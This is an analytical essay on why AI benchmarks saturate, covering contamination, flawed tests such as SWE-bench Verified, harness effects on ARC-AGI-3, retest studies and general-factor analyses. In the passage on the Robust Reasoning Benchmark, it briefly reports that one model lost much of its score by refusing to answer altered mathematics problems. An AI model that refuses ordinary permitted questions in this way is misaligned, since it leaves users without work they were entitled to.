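If models saturated benchmarks mainly by memorising public questions, benchmarks with private test items should take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support their conclusion that hiding test data doesn't prevent saturation. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four private benchmarks would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and the sample would then suggest that secrecy made no difference.

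Keeping test questions secret may not be enough, because developers still know what kind of question to expect. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated tuning for a fixed format narrows the gaps between models even when no questions leak. They add that their data are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it.

Several other supposed safeguards made little difference. Benchmarks that require free-form answers saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks saturated less than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to saturate less than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI, the current name of Chollet's ARC, as an example of a benchmark that had survived long exposure, but it saturated soon afterward. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs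 the benchmark, ten entries from June to November 2026 tie at 98.5% on the first version.

### Shortcuts or progress

Critics of benchmark suites can read this record as a series of targets that developers learned to hit. Each time, the field adopted a benchmark, tuned its systems for it and moved on when the scores stopped being informative. On the rival reading, models improved at language, mathematics and programming, and benchmarks saturated because a fixed test can't keep up with systems that are getting better. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation of a valid benchmark may simply mean that models have mastered its task. (Whether researchers then write harder tests out of curiosity or to avoid conceding the point is a separate dispute about moving goalposts.)

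High scores on a saturated benchmark could come from shortcuts or from the underlying ability, and results on a successor benchmark can help distinguish the two. If the gains came from shortcuts, models that score equally well on the old benchmark should do badly, or very unevenly, when first tested on the new one, whereas most of their skill should carry over if they acquired the underlying ability. Researchers can run a more controlled experiment by retesting models on reworded or newly written questions of the original kind.

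The ARC series provides an unusually clear set of scores for this comparison. The first two versions consist of grid puzzles and the third of games without instructions. When the third came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's table shows how some later models did on all three versions:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
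|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are tied on the first version and about two points apart on the second, but 70 points apart on the third. Anyone who had seen only their scores on the grid puzzles would have judged them about equally capable. Their near-mastery of the puzzles was therefore little indication of whether they could work out an unfamiliar game, which is consistent with the critics' reading.

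A low score on a successor is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because designers look for tasks that current models can't do. Humanity's Last Exam excluded candidate questions that leading models answered correctly, which partly explains why scores were below 10% at launch. A successor may also be harder for people. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on a task from the first ARC-AGI and about 300 seconds on one from the second. The fairest successor would contain new questions that people find as easy as the old ones, chosen without looking at any model's answers.

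The ARC Prize Foundation favours the view that models took a shortcut to high scores on its first two benchmarks, even though the test sets are private. A developer can ask a model to invent grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles would cover the possible tasks so densely that few private ones would require much adaptation. As evidence, the foundation cites a test in which Gemini 3's written reasoning used the benchmark's colour code correctly, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour. This shows that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC material, but not how much this raised its score or whether Google had trained for the benchmark on purpose.

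The rise in mathematics scores, by contrast, must at least partly reflect a real gain in mathematical ability, because OpenAI's models have also solved problems that had no known solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about networks whose answer could not have been in the training data. Scores on FrontierMath may also have risen because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to most of the original problems and solutions, as Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025.

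Even real mastery of a benchmark can be less complete than a score near the ceiling suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions in groups of four, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. Independent errors could account for much of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Someone who relies on a model for a long series of simple steps would still notice the difference.

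### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removing the faulty ones.

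OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

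Most of these flaws were in the hidden tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one bug report asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests would run only if the solution contained a function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

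If an honest solver could pass none of those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that. Near the top, a higher score would then no longer mean a better model, since a model could reach 90% only by knowing what the hidden tests required.

OpenAI found signs that models had been trained on benchmark material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning mentioned that the real project had added such a setting in about that version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to check for memorized material. All three had been exposed to some of it. Given little more than a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original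 repair, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

SWE-bench Verified became saturated through a combination of flawed questions and contamination. OpenAI concludes that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. The evidence for the flaws is strong, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". There is evidence of contamination in all three models, but it does not show how many points contamination adds. These problems cast less doubt on the earlier rise in scores than on later gains, because the audit included few of the problems that models already solved reliably, and a model that can repair hundreds of real faults has a useful skill even if it remembers some of the repairs.

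OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model could recite a complete repair, but the problems also come from public code, so models may eventually be able to.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to saturation in under six months. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two results differ mainly in the harness, the software that passes the model each new screen and sends back its moves.

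The benchmark scores efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful human takes h actions to finish a level and the model takes a actions, the model earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so forgetting the rules and using extra actions to rediscover them lowers the score substantially.

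OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long histories, and its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

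ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on OpenAI's reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all six settings. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

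The higher score deserves to be taken seriously because the adapter contains no information about the games, and the same memory features are useful in programming and other long tasks. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as testers disclose the settings and the cost. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, and we wouldn't judge how well people reason by that result.

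Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to write software harnesses for three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The gain came from the people who wrote the harness and was limited to games their strategies suited. Developers can also raise scores by combining many such aids. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around a freely available language model for an ARC Prize competition. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, which Frieder attributes to many complementary design and training choices. The year before, the best entry on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

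GPT-6 Astra's result is better evidence of transfer than mastery of a published list would be, because the foundation kept the test games private and made them deliberately different from the public ones. With the adapter, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It also kept compact notes on each game's objects and rules, which suggests it was working out how the game behaved. But "human level" is less demanding here than it may sound. Each game in the benchmark was finished by at least two of ten people, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

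However, Astra's developers knew the format and had 25 public examples. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that training on large numbers of imitation games could raise scores without improving anything else, as the foundation believes happened with the grid puzzles. Testing on private games doesn't rule this out, and ARC Prize doesn't say in its analysis of Astra whether OpenAI trained on anything similar. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish much between the leading models.

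ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and each move always has the same effect in the same situation, unlike most of what people do at work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, also called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. Hong (2026) tried that model on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and it did not meet the standard the organisation sets for an employee.

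## Experiments that retest models on new or altered questions

Retests try to change only the questions, unlike successor benchmarks, which are usually harder than the tests they replace. Researchers give the same models two tests of the same skill, as close as possible in difficulty, and compare the scores. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has learned something specific to the old questions should do worse on the new ones.

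### What a falling score can mean

Suppose a model gets 92% on a well-known test of 1,000 history questions and 86% on a new test of the same length. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. The fall of 6 points is about 4.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

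If a model scores lower on the new questions and chance is ruled out, several explanations remain. The new questions may be harder, or the model may have seen the old ones in training. Even if it saw none of them, it may have a narrow skill that works only on the old test, such as picking the longest answer.

Giving both tests to people helps separate these explanations. If students who have seen neither test also do 6 points worse on the new one, its questions are probably just harder. If they do equally well on both, difficulty is a less likely explanation, though a question can be harder for a model in ways that people hardly notice. Models released before the old test are another control, since they cannot have trained on it. Researchers need further evidence to tell contamination from narrow skill, such as whether the model can recite the old questions. Some models could do this with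 SWE-bench Verified.

### Rebuilt tests: ImageNet and school mathematics

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny pictures. They followed the original procedures closely. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels. They then tested a decade's worth of image classifiers on 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

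To find the cause, they split the difference in error rates into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here S is the old test, S′ is the new one, and D and D′ are the larger pools of pictures that S and S′ represent. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test, the second is the difference in difficulty between the pools, and the third is chance variation in drawing the new sample. Chance could account for only about 1 point on ImageNet.

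A single model can't show how much of the rest comes from tuning and how much from difficulty, but a series of models can. Researchers had tuned classifiers on the same test pictures for years. If that had produced much of the progress, the later and better models should have lost the most on the new test. They lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the scores closely follow the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

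so a model with 60% on the old test would get about 46% on the new one, a loss of 14 points, while a model with 80% would get about 69%, a loss of 11. The rankings barely changed either. The best model on the old test came third on the new one, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, came 64th on both.

Recht and colleagues could restore the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate pictures. They conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder and that tuning to the test was an unlikely explanation for the drop in accuracy. This conclusion supports the benchmark more than the models, because it means a small change in how people select photographs can lower a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points. Later work has supported the finding about rankings. According to *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*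 (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), the order of models on ImageNet also holds on other image tests and under major changes to the data, but language models often change places from one benchmark to the next.

Language models train on text from all over the internet, which may include the test itself, a problem that ImageNet classifiers mostly did not have. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems published in 2021, is an obvious candidate for such leakage. One of its problems is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he sends two friends a three-page letter each, twice a week (the answer is 624). Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems of this kind, called GSM1k, without using language models. They matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the number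 of steps in the solution and the size of the answer.

They also ran several controls.

- People who saw four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. With so few people, this can't exclude a small difference in difficulty, but it gives no sign that the new problems were harder.
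- Two models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets. This is weak evidence, because models that old solve very few such problems.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at nearly every size. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems also tended to lose more on the new ones (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that some models had partly memorised GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the gap could also come from imperfect matching between the two sets of problems or from habits tied to GSM8K's style.

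The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, lost almost no accuracy on the new problems. Either their developers had kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Under either explanation, a model that can solve nearly all of the new problems has the skill being tested, even if it also remembers the old ones.

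Even the models that did worse on the new problems kept most of their scores. Phi-2's score on GSM8K was inflated, but most of it reflected real ability. The model scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

### Altered questions: HANS and GSM-Symbolic

Researchers who suspect that a model relies on a shortcut can write questions on which the shortcut fails. MNLI, one of the tasks in GLUE, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model could often succeed by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", because the second doesn't follow from the first. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced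 HANS, a test containing many such pairs. Models trained on MNLI, including Google's BERT, one of the best at the time, did very poorly on them. This is good evidence that the models had learned the shortcut. It doesn't show how often they would fail on ordinary sentences, because McCoy and colleagues chose pairs on which the shortcut fails.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) altered GSM8K problems in a less targeted way. It turned 100 problems into templates and used them to produce 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Nearly all of the 25 models tested scored lower on average on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drops ranged from negligible for GPT-4o to several points.

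Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered one model's accuracy by more than 65%, and o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, also did significantly worse than it had without them. The researchers suggest that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate the steps in their training data.

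The evidence from the irrelevant remarks is much stronger than the evidence from new names and numbers. With only 100 original problems, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a loss of a few points could easily be chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between problems, and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. The larger numbers accounted for half of the significant results that remained after further tests with other prompts. Almost every model did worse, but all of them took the same 100 original problems, so they would all tend to lose points if those problems were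 slightly easier than the new versions. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant remarks.

Tests on newer models suggest that the gap has shrunk for the strongest ones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reuses the same 100 problems and reports that stronger models cope with most changes of format and wording, but still fail badly on questions with impossible premises, which they should decline to answer. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes 13 kinds of change to the text of problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, but open models lost far more, and some fell to zero on certain alterations. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer rather than because it answered wrongly.

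Rewording can still lower scores, especially on older tests. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), 14 recent models consistently did worse on reworded versions of GSM8K and its variants. The same rewording method lowered accuracy by about 5% on part of a benchmark from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. One would expect this pattern if models had memorised parts of the older tests, but three benchmarks on different subjects are too few to establish that age is the cause.

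### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can also gain an advantage by practising the type of task a test uses, without seeing the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes scores misleading when some models have practised more than others.

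They compared 56 models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, and fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computing power used to train it, and r is the score from guessing. Below the threshold c a model only guesses, and above it accuracy rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

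They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant. In a further test, they trained only the older models and reproduced an advantage of about the original size.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the newer models led mainly because they had more practice. But training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics. If the older models caught up by gaining skills the newer ones already had, the original lead was a real difference in skill, even if it came from practice.

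The evidence for multiple-choice questions is clearer. The standard method for ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's ARC) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) doesn't show the model a list of lettered options. Under that method, the newer models did no better than older ones. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models outscored the older ones. The content had not changed, so the lead came from familiarity with the format.

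Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several models that other teams had built from it by further training in mathematical reasoning. Those models led the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then trained each model, including the original, on one question with its answer. Next, each model answered the test questions repeatedly, and training rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer, right or wrong. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared. This training provided only one correct answer, so it can hardly have taught the original model the missing mathematics, and most of the lead probably came from familiarity with the task.

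One derived model, trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its advantage, so not all gains from further training are superficial. Low scores can also reflect unfamiliarity with a test rather than a lack of skill. On a test of medical diagnosis, models that initially scored low reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same kind of preparation.

Equal preparation also makes benchmarks agree more on how models rank. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first testing the models as they were and then after training each one for the benchmark. Two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before this training and 88% after it (Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from an average of 0.52 to 0.76). The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the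 largest ones. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before testing ranks the models by their underlying quality and gives developers a stable set of best strategies, which current benchmarks do not provide.

### Medical questions without their pictures

If a question can't be answered without an X-ray, a model should do no better than guess when the X-ray is missing. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tried this and other changes on six models. Their questions, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the medical journal *JAMA*, pair a description of a patient with one or more images. These are the results for GPT-5:

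| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove images, all NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove images, all JAMA questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove images, 175 NEJM questions that require them | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the options on those 175, without images | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffle the options on those 175, with images | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, without images | 37.7% | 20.0% |
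| Swap the image for one that fits a wrong option, 40 questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The JAMA result mostly shows a weakness of the benchmark. GPT-5 could answer most of the questions from the text, so a high score is weak evidence that it can read medical images.

The 175 questions are more revealing because clinicians agreed that they required the image. GPT-5 scored 37.7% on them without the images, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It may have memorised some of the questions, which are often available online, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct. Its score fell to 20% when the wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones, which suggests that it had been using the original set of options as a clue. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which was arguably the best response.

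Gu and colleagues also treat the effect of shuffling as evidence of a shortcut, but that interpretation is doubtful. The 5.7-point loss is ten questions out of 175, only slightly more than one standard error. When images were included, shuffling raised the score by 4.6 points, an increase they attribute partly to chance.

Swapping the images caused the largest fall, 31.6 points, which is too large to be due to chance. Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely on brittle associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. GPT-5 must still have used the new images often, because it scored 51.7%. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its earlier answers and scored at most about 17%, since the correct answer to every question had changed.

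Scores under these stricter conditions did improve from one generation of models to the next, and Gu and colleagues accept this improvement as a real but modest gain in ability.

### Contaminating models on purpose

In all these studies, researchers have to infer what a model saw in training. They can avoid this by putting test questions into the training data themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ordinary text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to how many problems the models solved, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

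The gain came entirely from memorisation. The models solved at most 0.04% of the problems when the wording or numbers were changed, so a retest can expose this kind of contamination completely. However, the largest model had only 344 million parameters and couldn't do competition mathematics to begin with. If a model already has some of the skill, memory and ability both contribute to its score, and a retest should remove only part of it.

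Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used deliberate contamination to check how well retests work. They analysed existing results for 47 public models and 74 models that another team had trained under known conditions. Most of those 74 had been trained on test questions. On average, training on the original questions raised a model's score on them by about 19 points relative to its score on reworded versions. Training only on legitimate practice questions produced no such gap.

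On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions, because the rewording had made the questions harder. Without clean models for comparison, Xiao and Cheng would have judged every model contaminated. Their method also missed models trained on the reworded questions, since those models did well on them. A third set of newly written questions revealed their contamination.

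For the public models, the rankings on original and reworded questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. One deliberately contaminated model, by contrast, fell 17 places on GSM8K. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises the public models' scores roughly equally. But very little contamination in any of them would explain the stable rankings just as well. The public models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't settle how reliable today's rankings are. Even a correct ranking can't show whether the best model is generally intelligent.

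### Fresh questions of a familiar kind

A model that does well on reworded questions may still have only a narrow skill. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of problems in a set from the programming contest site Codeforces. Developers normally filter out text that matches a test, but none of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

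They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in the form of short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half used in training and the unseen half. In a more realistic experiment, only 4 in every 10,000 training items were duplicates, the rate they had estimated for real training data. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

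Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, though they admit that their comparison benchmarks were imperfect. Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the one they paired with MuSR, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. They also paired a set of logic puzzles with science questions.

Like GSM1k, the unseen half of MuSR contains new questions of the same kind as the originals. The whole 20-point gain would count as real skill on such a retest, and it is real skill at those puzzles. So the leading models' small losses on GSM1k show that they hadn't merely memorised GSM8K, but not that training on school mathematics had made them better at anything else. The statistical guarantee for held-out tests has the same limit, because it covers only further questions from the same source.

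A more direct test of transfer is to train a model on some benchmarks and score it on another. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on nine of the ten public tests in the HELM Lite suite and scoring it on the tenth. The paper presents the experiment as a case of strong leaderboard scores "without meaningful generalization". But an experiment on such a small, old model provides little evidence about what larger models learn from varied training.

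Most retests stay within a single domain, so even a system that transfers nothing between domains, such as the dispatcher with its fifty specialists, could pass them.

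## Whether scores on broad suites predict performance elsewhere

Researchers can test whether real AI systems are like the dispatcher and its specialists by checking whether scores on some tasks predict the score on a task they left out. If models that do well at law and arithmetic also tend to do well at programming, a test of law and arithmetic measures more than the ability to answer its own questions.

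Defenders of broad suites need evidence of this kind, because the great effort it takes to prepare for many tasks one at a time doesn't show how well a system will do on tasks outside the suite.

### A general factor across language models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others too. He proposed that a single quantity, g, influenced all the scores. Psychologists call such a quantity a general factor and measure its importance by the share of variance it explains, which is roughly how much of the difference between test-takers' scores one number per person can account for. In people, two mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

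In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for the same pattern in AI. They took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies to leave 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

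These figures are higher than the human ones partly because many of the tests were very long, which reduces chance variation. Among the six shortest, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full IQ battery. None involved spatial puzzles, and three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so those three were practically one test. For this reason Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor artificial general intelligence. They also leave open whether the models have intelligence or only expertise.

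Other researchers have found a similar factor with different models and tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed models trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten standard benchmarks, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used five.

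| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The share of variance that the first factor explains depends heavily on which models and tests are included, so the differences between these rows don't mean much. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first factor explains only about half the variance in a collection limited to benchmarks created since 2023. A second, weaker factor separates models good at multi-step computer tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The title refers to this factor as "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models dominate the first group.

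Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the other end. They assumed that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark a single difficulty D, then checked how well this fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. If α is 2 and the model is half a unit above the difficulty, it should get 73%.

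On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, this formula explained 71% of the variance on average. That is a good fit for one number per model, but the researchers had estimated those numbers from the same scores. Their comparison with an outside measure, the time horizon, is more informative. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The capability number explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Combining many benchmarks therefore seems to capture something that most of them don't measure on their own.

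### Thomson's model

Even a very strong general factor doesn't prove that there is a general ability. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed this in 1916 with a model in which tests correlate only because the sets of abilities they draw on overlap. The following version uses convenient numbers.

1. There are 100 independent skills. Each test-taker's level on one skill is unrelated to their level on any other, and all the skills vary equally, with a variance of 1.
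2. A test draws on 60 of these skills at random, and the score is the sum of the test-taker's levels on them. The variance of the score is therefore 60.
3. A second test draws on another random 60. Each skill in the first test has a 60% chance of being in the second, so the two tests share 36 skills on average.
4. Only the shared skills make the scores vary together, so the covariance is 36, and the correlation is 36/60 = 0.6.

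Twelve such tests would all correlate at about 0.6, and factor analysis would yield a general factor that explains about 60% of the variance, even though the model contains only 100 separate skills and no general ability. In language models, the general factor explains a similar share, 65.6%. If each test drew on 73 skills, the average correlation would be 0.73, the same as Ilić and Gignac found.

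This shows that a general factor doesn't imply a single underlying ability. It weakens the case for broad suites much less, because that case doesn't require a single ability. In Thomson's model, the total score on twelve tests would still correlate at about 0.75 with a thirteenth test drawn from the same pool. Mastery would be even more informative. A system with the highest possible score on all twelve tests would almost certainly have all 100 skills and do equally well on the thirteenth, because the chance that a given skill appears in none of the twelve is 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000.

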